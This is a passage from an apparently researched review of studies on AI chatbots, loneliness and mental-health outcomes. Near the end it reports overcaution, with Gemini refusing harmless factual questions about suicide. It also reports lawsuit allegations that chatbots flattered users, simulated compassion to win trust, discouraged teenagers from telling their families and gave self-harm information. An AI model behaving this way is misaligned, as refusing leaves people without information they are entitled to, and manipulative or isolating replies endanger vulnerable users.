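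The participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to benefit, as people often expect to from a break from their phones. They had all agreed to stop using it for $40 a week, which would have put off anyone who depended on it heavily. Only 442 of the 625 completed the later survey, so the larger figure of 0.16 is less reliable than it looks. The trial is evidence that ordinary, freely chosen AI use can leave people slightly lonelier, but it is weaker evidence that confiding in AI does.

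### How far the results fit together

Differences in time scale explain the most obvious conflict between the findings. A chat can make people feel less lonely for an hour but leave them just as lonely as before, or slightly lonelier, a month later. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long data, most of the relief appears to have gone by the next day. The French trial doesn't contradict the finding of immediate relief, because its researchers didn't measure mood straight after a conversation.

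The longer trials also conflict less than they seem to. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial found no effect, while the French trial by Fréget and colleagues found a harmful one. But 155 people finished the Replika trial, which gave it a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, five times the effect that the French trial could reliably detect. Li's comparison between Sam and the journal has a similar margin. Both smaller trials could easily have missed a harm of the size that may have occurred in France, or an equally small benefit. They are evidence against the idea that a few weeks with a chatbot will make the average person much less lonely. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI can't show whether using a chatbot changes loneliness, because all its participants used one.

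The result depends just as much on what the chatbot is compared with. Jessie compared well with 15 minutes of doing nothing, less well with YouTube, and was no better than a stranger. Sam did no better than a sentence in a journal and worse than a fellow student. The same chatbot could help a lonely person who would otherwise spend the evening doing nothing and harm one who would otherwise ring a friend.

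A stranger was no better than a chatbot after 15 minutes but clearly better after two weeks. This may be because the strangers on Mechanical Turk would never speak again, so they could benefit only from that one conversation, whereas the students were starting to get to know each other. Each conversation between students could make the next one easier and might lead to a meeting, while Sam offered much the same on the fourteenth day as on the first. If this explanation is right, a single conversation is a poor test of the main advantage people have over chatbots, which is that they can become part of one's life.

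Who takes part probably matters too, although there is less evidence for this. The French trial was meant to represent all adults, many of whom are not lonely. In the pilot, the median loneliness score was 5 on a scale from 3 to 9, and someone who already scores 3 cannot improve. The average could therefore hide a benefit for the loneliest participants. The researchers planned to check this by comparing people above and below the median.

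One trial suggests that very lonely people can benefit. PsyPost reports that researchers randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students to a Replika group or a control group, and that the Replika users became less lonely. The Replika users followed a detailed plan that included regularly describing their emotional states, having deeper conversations and completing psychological assessments. This is more structured than chatting with a companion at will, so either the programme's structure or the severity of the students' loneliness could explain why they did better than participants in the other trials.

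Older people who live alone may be another exception. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. For someone who rarely leaves home, a chatbot may have little human contact to displace. But loneliness also fell among the people who only filled in De Freitas's daily survey and among Li's journal writers, so a decline during a programme is weak evidence that the chatbot helped unless similar people without it improved less.

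## Whether AI conversation replaces human contact

Displacement means that AI conversation takes the place of contact with people. For example, a woman who used to phone her brother on Sunday evenings now talks to a chatbot instead. The rival account, compensation, is that people turn to AI because they already lack company. If the woman's brother died last year, she may talk to the chatbot on evenings when she would otherwise have no one to talk to. In both cases, a survey would find that she talks to a chatbot a lot and to her family very little.

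Chatbots could displace human contact simply by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. AI can also take over small jobs that people used to ask of one another, such as suggesting a recipe or checking a letter. And it may weaken the motive to seek company. *Against frictionless AI* compares loneliness to hunger or pain, a signal that gets people to accept an invitation or ring a friend they haven't seen for months. Someone who soothes the feeling with a chatbot may never act on it. Guingrich and Graziano's trial gives some reason to doubt this last effect, since the Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, at least for the first two weeks.

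Compensation combines two claims: people with few ties are the most likely to turn to AI for company, and they get more out of it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* supports the second claim by arguing that an extra chance to talk matters less to someone whose family and friends already listen. The first claim could be true without the second if lonely people seek out chatbots but get nothing from them. But the first claim may also be wrong. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises the possibility that people who feel secure in their relationships are more open to an unusual kind of companion because they have less to fear from trying one.

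| | If AI displaces people | If AI compensates for a lack of people |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses AI for company | Could be anyone | Mostly people with few ties |
| When someone starts using AI more | They see less of other people | They see as much of other people as before |
| When someone loses access to AI | They see more of other people | They see as much of other people as before, and those with few ties feel lonelier |

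Loneliness and chatbot use can also increase each other. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot, which may then give them less reason to go out. A one-day survey can test only the first row of the table.

### Companion users at a single point in time

In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions. To measure social networks, the researchers asked participants how many relatives and how many friends they could talk to about private matters.

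People with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the app. Overall, 11.8% named it, and the likelihood was about three percentage points higher for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller. This fits the idea that people use chatbots to compensate for limited human contact, but the link was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions or from their chats. Single people were about five percentage points less likely than people in a relationship to name companionship as their main reason, although they might seem to need a companion most.

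Companionship came first for 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, but far more used the app as a companion. When asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one companionable conversation. Some of this was fiction, since Character.AI is popular for role-play, and a user who writes a love scene with a character does not necessarily want that character as a companion.

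These people had lower wellbeing than the other users (β = −0.48). β is a regression coefficient, the difference in wellbeing associated with a given difference in another factor when the other measured factors are equal. This gap is about half a point on a scale where the typical user scored a little under 5, or roughly 0.36 standard deviations. Wellbeing was also lower among people who described the chatbot as a companion (−0.32) and among those whose chats were more companionable (−0.27).

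Heavier use in general was associated with higher wellbeing (β = 0.27). But the measure of heavy use included emotional connection to the chatbots as well as time spent, so it partly reflects how much people liked the app, and contented people may like most things more. Among those who donated chats, heavier users did not have higher wellbeing than lighter users.

The gap in wellbeing between companionship-first users and everyone else was larger among people more willing to disclose. It was 0.28 points at an average level of disclosure, 0.66 points one standard deviation above the average, and absent one standard deviation below. Confiding in a chatbot may be bad for lonely people, but low wellbeing may also lead people to confide more. In the chats that revealed most, 61% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and people in that state have low wellbeing and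 a lot to confide. The pattern was also not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using the app mainly for companionship changed the link between small networks and low wellbeing. People with few confidants were worse off either way. The test was not very sensitive, because so few people put companionship first, but a second statistical comparison favoured the simpler model, without any such change, by more than six to one. Press accounts have nonetheless made the study sound like proof that chatbots harm isolated people. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* states that users with limited networks felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots, and PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study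 finds* (2026) also singles out people with small networks. The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot show whether they became lonelier after using chatbots.

The result for heavy use is even less consistent with the press accounts. Heavier use was associated with wellbeing 0.36 points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation below average in size, but only 0.14 points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation above average. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substitution, because having a large network made less difference to the wellbeing of heavy users. But the result is equally consistent with compensation, because the wellbeing advantage associated with heavy use was largest among people with the smallest networks. The survey can't show which interpretation is correct.

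### Following people for a year

Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the year-long study from the previous section, covered 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. They answered up to four surveys, four months apart, about how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. At any one time, 26% to 30% had done so, according to Hedrih.

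People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, as we would expect if people use chatbots to compensate for loneliness. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk and Dunn therefore suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other.

Suppose a man answers surveys in March and July. The researchers can test whether his chatbot use in March predicts how isolated he feels in July beyond what his isolation in March already predicted. If it does, his isolation at the start doesn't fully explain the July result. But suppose his closest friendship began to weaken in February. He might chat more in March because of it and not feel the full loss until July, which would make the chatbot look like the cause. Folk and Dunn accounted for break-ups, house moves, new relationships and new babies,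 but many other changes in people's lives could produce the same pattern.

The result also depended on the measure of loneliness. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with one question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant fall in connection. Dunn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that a few months of chatbot use is unlikely to change a person's whole self-image, while passing feelings of isolation can shift more easily.

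Measurement error could also explain this result. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so some people who were already very isolated in March will have given an answer that understated it. If they also used chatbots a lot, their use would predict a higher score in July even if it hadn't made them more isolated. A more reliable measure reduces this error and therefore the apparent effect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, which seems right. They also measured how isolated people felt, and a person can feel more isolated while seeing as many friends as before.

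In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, asking among other things about their contact with people, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done so before, which suggests that people who start using chatbots for other reasons can come to use them for companionship.

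At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The product of the two links estimates how much of the difference in wellbeing runs through human contact. For intensity of use, that is about

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

so a user one standard deviation more involved than average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The paper concludes that reduced contact "mainly" explains why committed users fared worse. Its own figures suggest a smaller role. After the researchers accounted for contact, a difference of 0.05 to 0.06 remained, more than twice as large as the part that contact explained. The remainder was not statistically significant, but a sample of 439 would often miss an effect of that size.

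A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Someone who moved to a new town between the surveys might see fewer people and chat more for that reason alone. Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them, and those who did return had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure.

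### What happened when people gave up AI

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues tests the third row of the table directly. People who gave up AI assistants for 14 days became slightly less lonely than people who gave them up for one day. The 14-day group also reported more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and felt that they had more social support (β = 0.10).

The evidence that people who went without a chatbot also spent more time socialising is weaker. Averaged over the two weeks, their time with others rose by 0.13 standard deviations more than the control group's, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.077). But the gap widened by about 0.024 standard deviations a day. If it grew steadily, it started near zero and reached about 0.3 by the end, which would explain the small average. People may need some days without a chatbot before they start to socialise more.

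Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for work, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants lost a source of help and turned to other people for it. Some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Such requests are also a small form of social contact. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken gets only the cooking time, but if he asks his mother, he also hears about her week, and she has the pleasure of being useful.

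Brief exchanges of this sort can matter more than people expect. In 2014 Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn asked some customers at a coffee shop to smile and chat with the barista and others to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted left in a better mood and with a stronger sense of belonging. An assistant that answers every practical question also makes life more efficient by removing brief exchanges with other people.

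If this is right, a chatbot can displace a friend without acting like one. Most worry about displacement concerns companion apps, which people deliberately use for company. But someone who asks ChatGPT to proofread a speech isn't trying to replace anyone, and may not notice that a year ago he would have read it to his flatmate.

But there is little evidence for this explanation. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and about the same share described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, which is about 20 people if everyone who finished the study answered. Slightly more (9.2%) said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and 8.5% felt more present in conversations. Giving up any absorbing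 program might have produced these last two changes.

The two-week group did not work significantly longer hours without AI, as they would be expected to if AI had been saving them time to spend with friends. Nor does AI seem simply to take up time that people would otherwise spend with others, because those who had used it for longer each day did not benefit more from the break. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Perhaps it takes a couple of years to lose the habit of asking people things, although early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

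The participants reported their own social contact, and those who expected the break to do them good may have remembered more conversations. Also, only 74% of the control group completed the survey at the end of the experiment, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining, while the controls could earn less than $6. The results held up when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the difference in completion rates.

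*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which assigned 981 people to chat with a chatbot by text or voice and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Neither the medium nor the topic made a significant difference to how much they socialised. Personal conversations may therefore be no more likely than others to replace human contact, but everyone used a chatbot, so all the conversations might have reduced contact equally. The increase in dinners eaten alone in the French trial remains the main experimental sign that personal conversations in particular reduce contact.

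### Who gains and who loses

If AI helps some people and harms others, an average can hide both effects. In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that researchers should stop asking whether companions are good or bad and ask who benefits and who bears the risks. They warn that without safeguards, the people who most need human support will be the most exposed to harm. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the idea in terms of social wealth, with AI serving as a practice partner for people who have plenty of friends and as a replacement for friends for people who have none.

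A person with friends could plausibly use a chatbot to prepare for seeing them. In a recent experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and two colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. Here, talking to a machine led to more human contact, but only because the participants already had someone to talk to.

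Displacement could also harm isolated people more. If a chatbot replaces one phone call a week, someone who makes twenty loses 5% of them, while someone who makes two loses half. Someone who makes no calls has none to lose, so the risk may be greatest for people who have one or two relationships and are about to neglect them, and lower for those who are completely alone. The published results from Zhao and colleagues do not include a test of whether giving up AI helped people with few friends more than people with many.

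The Character.AI survey gives the inequality argument little support. If companions harmed isolated people more, companionship use should go with a larger drop in wellbeing among people with small networks, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it does. Inequality could still grow if the harm were the same for everyone but isolated people used companions more. The survey allows a rough estimate of how much. Compare users whose networks are one standard deviation below average with users one standard deviation above. The first group is about six percentage points more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. If such use really did lower wellbeing by 0.48 points, it would widen the gap between the groups by

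0.06 × 0.48 ≈ 0.03 points.

The gap is already about one point, so companionship use would account for about 3% of it. The estimate covers only people who had already chosen Character.AI. If isolated people are also much more likely to install the app, the real figure would be higher.

The effect of talking to a chatbot depends largely on what else a person could be doing. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating when a person is starving and has nothing better. This is the most sensible case for using chatbots to compensate for missing human contact, and it fits a housebound widow better than a student with many neighbours. Dunn also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people over the long term. The small Replika trial with severely lonely students is encouraging, but it tested a structured programme rather than everyday use.

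Replacing human contact with AI may also hurt people who never use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* points out that human relationships are mutual, so a person who turns from friends to an AI leaves those friends with less company. The studies described here measured loneliness only among people who used AI, not among their friends and relatives.

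## Treating symptoms and failing people in crisis

Wellbeing covers how people feel and function in general, including loneliness and time spent with friends. The symptoms of a disorder are narrower. A doctor who suspects depression asks about low mood, poor sleep, guilt and loss of interest, often using the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27. In an acute crisis, someone may come to serious harm within hours or days, for example because they are thinking of suicide or have lost touch with reality.

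A chatbot can improve a user's wellbeing but fail to treat their symptoms or help them in a crisis. A student may feel more cheerful after a month with a friendly app while her panic attacks continue as before. Researchers judge wellbeing and symptoms by group averages, which a few bad conversations hardly affect, but a single bad reply in a crisis can do great damage. Most trials are too small to detect such failures. If 100 people use a chatbot and none comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. A manner that suits ordinary sadness can also be wrong in an emergency, when the user may need someone to disagree with them and get help.

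### Better wellbeing, unchanged symptoms

A trial of a wellness app shows how differently an app can affect wellbeing and symptoms. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the student is feeling, discusses it briefly and suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone.

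By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it (*d* = 0.33). Their loneliness also fell slightly faster and their sense of belonging grew. But the app made no significant difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues point out that the students were not ill at the start and used the app only lightly, so there was little room for symptoms to improve.

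The benefits are modest. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and the groups diverged significantly over time on six, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Chance is unlikely to explain all six, but it could explain one or two. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. Researchers without such ties collected the data.

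Flourish did better on loneliness than Replika or the assigned conversations in the French trial, perhaps because it kept suggesting that students turn to other people. The trial cannot confirm this because nobody used a version of the app without those suggestions.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a therapy chatbot, produced much larger changes in people who were already unwell. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used online advertisements to recruit 210 American adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could continue using it for another four. Users sent an average of 260 messages each,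 according to The Mental Elf's appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in worries about weight and body image. These percentages describe only the people who used Therabot. According to The Mental Elf, their PHQ-9 scores fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks, but the scores of people on the waiting list also fell, by 4.2 points. Therabot might therefore account for 3.7 points, a little under half of its users' improvement.

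That is still a substantial benefit. The effect on anxiety was large (*d* = 0.79 at eight weeks). The effect on weight concerns was less certain, at 0.63 with a margin of error from 0.07 to 1.18. Dartmouth describes some participants as having a diagnosed eating disorder, but *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that this group was at raised risk and had no established disorder, so for eating disorders the trial is evidence more about prevention than treatment.

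In the Therabot trial, which had 106 users, staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them and contacted participants when something went wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The results therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by people. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

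### What a waiting list cannot rule out

People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a month later without treatment. Comparing treated people with those on a waiting list accounts for this, because both groups have the same chance to recover on their own, but it cannot show which part of a treatment helped. Anyone who receives a new app also receives attention, a daily routine and a reason to expect improvement, and a good self-help book might provide much of the same. People on the list know they have nothing yet, so some may feel let down or delay looking for other help until their turn comes.

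A Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It tested a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and gradually face what they fear, in adults with social anxiety. Some participants received written feedback on their exercises from a human therapist, usually a psychology student near the end of clinical training. Others received feedback drafted by an OpenAI model and checked by a psychologist. A third group took the course without feedback, and a fourth was placed on a waiting list.

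Compared with the waiting list, the treated groups improved by 13.6 points on a 68-point scale of social anxiety (*d* = 1.23), a very large effect. But people who took the course without any feedback did about as well as those who received it, so the improvement seems to have come from the course itself, with no noticeable benefit from the AI or the therapists. A trial that compared the AI feedback only with a waiting list would have made the feedback look very effective.

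The feedback may have had a small or moderate benefit that the trial didn't detect. The researchers stopped the trial early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group answered the final questionnaire.

### Comparisons with human help

The Swedish trial also tested whether AI feedback was as good as human feedback. Failing to find a difference would not show this, so in a non-inferiority test researchers decide in advance how much worse the AI could be and still count as good enough, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. Hlynsson and colleagues set the limit at 3.3 points. People with AI feedback ended up 1.2 points more anxious on average than those with human feedback, but the true difference could have been anywhere from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 points against it. Because that range extends past the limit,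 the trial left the question open.

The researchers also gave false information about the feedback's source to half of the people who received it. What participants were told had no detectable effect on their anxiety or on their bond with whoever they thought was helping them. Yet before treatment, 74% of the people screened for the trial had rated human feedback as more credible. Doubts about AI may do more to deter people from starting a treatment than to undermine it once they have started.

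In the largest of the 2026 trials, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026) appears to describe the same trial with 977 students, and gives average scores for anxiety on the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21, and for depression on the PHQ-9.

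| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression before | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Kai's users did about two points better on anxiety than students in group therapy. More than half of that gap came from anxiety rising in the therapy group, while Kai's users improved by less than one point. The students may have been under growing strain, since the trial ran through Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. If so, Kai mainly kept its users' anxiety from getting worse. Kai's advantage on depression was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

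Group therapy was also a weak comparison. It did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, even though a licensed psychologist led each 90-minute session. With about 20 students in a group, nobody can have had much individual attention, whereas Kai's users could talk about their own problems whenever they wanted and did so for about 82 minutes a week. The result is good evidence that Kai works better than a large weekly group for students with mild anxiety, but it is little evidence of how Kai would compare with individual therapy.

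Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear whether the students felt less depressed or anxious, despite the better numbers. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to ConsultantLive (2026). The second paper calls the trial pre-registered but gives a registration date of 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began.

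Lonely students seem to have gained the most from Kai. Its effect on anxiety was about 2.9 points for students with high loneliness and 1.1 for those with low loneliness, and the loneliest wrote about twice as much to it. This fits the idea that chatbots help people who lack company, at least with anxiety. Shoshani and colleagues measured loneliness only at the start, so their results do not show whether Kai made anyone less lonely.

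Smaller trials have been less encouraging. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assigned 90 anxious young adults in China to a chatbot, a trained student counsellor posing as a chatbot, or no treatment (*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*). After four weeks, neither treatment was clearly better than no treatment. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, and participants could use it only in scheduled sessions, without the constant availability that many users value.

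In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. Among 185 adults, the therapy chatbot's users had somewhat better scores for depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It leaves open whether the good results for Therabot carry over to ChatGPT, which matters because most people who confide in AI use a general-purpose assistant.

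Pooled results suggest that the average benefit is smaller than the Therabot trial implies. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The benefit peaked at about eight weeks, and the analysis found no substantial effect on either condition three months after treatment. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* found a larger effect on depression (0.40) and almost none on anxiety (0.03). Many of the pooled trials tested older, scripted programs, so the averages may understate what newer models can do. But there is little evidence yet that newer chatbots bring lasting relief. Kai's users kept their gains for three months, but a third of the trial's participants had dropped out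 by then, and Therabot's researchers stopped measuring at eight weeks.

These trials also provide almost no evidence about people in crisis, because researchers tend to exclude them. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone at significant risk of suicide, Shoshani and colleagues students who were acutely suicidal, and Huang and colleagues people who had recently attempted suicide. This precaution is reasonable, but participants can still have a crisis during a trial. In Sweden, 11 participants, about a tenth of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire about negative experiences during treatment.

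### The claim that companion apps prevent suicide

People who defend companion apps often say that the apps save lives. The claim goes back to a 2024 paper by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in *npj Mental Health Research*. The researchers surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month, and 30 of them (3%) said that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. They brought this up without being asked about it directly, which makes it less likely that they were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

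Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot show that Replika prevents suicide. Everyone in the survey had kept using the app and had agreed to fill in a long questionnaire about it, so the survey missed people who gave up on Replika after it upset them, and anyone who had died. It also had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass within hours or days whatever a person does. Someone who was talking to Replika when the worst moment passed might credit the app.

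The claim has also become stronger when repeated. De Freitas writes that 3% of users said the app helped prevent them from committing suicide, whereas the paper's summary refers to suicidal thoughts. The difference matters because most people who think about suicide do not attempt it. According to a US government survey for 2022, about 13 million adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 1.6 million had attempted it.

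A trial large enough to show whether an app prevents suicide would be extremely hard to run. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Researchers would need to follow roughly 336,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting an app that halved this rate. They could recruit far fewer if they studied people at high risk, or measured suicidal thoughts instead of deaths, but then they would be responsible for what the chatbot said to people in danger.

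In later research, De Freitas reports that audits of companion apps found they often respond inappropriately to users who mention depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm. These findings don't contradict what the 30 students reported, since an app can comfort some people and fail others, but they do make it risky to rely on a companion app for suicide prevention.

### Deaths, lawsuits and the companies' replies

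Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that a character drew him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that the product did not respond effectively when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI expressed condolences and said it had added protections for young users. It also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death.

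Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and gave him information that he could use to harm himself. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he began using it, and that he broke its rules by getting round its safeguards. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still give dangerous replies.

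In both cases, the death and the existence of the conversations are documented. The families and companies still dispute whether the chatbot contributed to the death and whether the company should have foreseen it. In its complaint or reply, each side also quotes the messages that best support its case.

Seven suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths by suicide, and by October 2026 there were dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company.

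On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their state's consumer protection law. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and in some cases encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties.

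According to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026), Arizona alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If that is true, some teenagers confided in ChatGPT partly because it steered them away from people who could have helped.

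OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. The Associated Press notes that the events alleged in the suits may all have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or similar tasks. That may well be right, but the lawsuits concern the rare conversations that went badly wrong.

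Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with its characters. The company said it was responding to questions from regulators and to news reports about the effects of open-ended chat on teenagers. The change removed the kind of conversation at issue in the lawsuits, but it works only if the company can tell who is under 18. It may also have cut some teenagers off from characters they relied on, and no study described here tracked how they fared.

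### Why individual cases cannot give a rate

Calculating the rate of harm requires a count of harmful outcomes and a count of everyone who used the product, and lawsuits provide neither. Many families never learn what a relative wrote to a chatbot, and most of those who do will not sue. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide do not appear in court records.

Even a complete count of users who died by suicide would not show whether chatbots affect the risk without a comparison. Suppose that 100 million Americans use chatbots and die by suicide at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year. Then 14,000 users would die in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 140 more or fewer deaths a year, which would matter enormously to the families but be almost impossible to see in the total. For the same reason, neither the lawsuits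 nor the 30 Replika users can establish whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

Individual cases can still show that a chatbot is capable of giving a harmful reply. If a chat log shows it encouraging a child to hide suicidal thoughts from his parents, its maker has a fault to fix, even if such replies are rare.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers can measure how often chatbots give bad replies by sending them prepared messages. In 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had graded the questions by how dangerous a direct answer could be. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between, and Gemini often declined to answer even harmless requests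 for facts. A refusal can also do harm if it leaves a worried parent without basic information.

Companion apps seem to handle crises much worse than general-purpose assistants. In another 2025 study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers and wrote to 25 chatbots about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. The assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time, and the companions about 22%. A companion that stays in character may treat a plea for help as part of the fiction.

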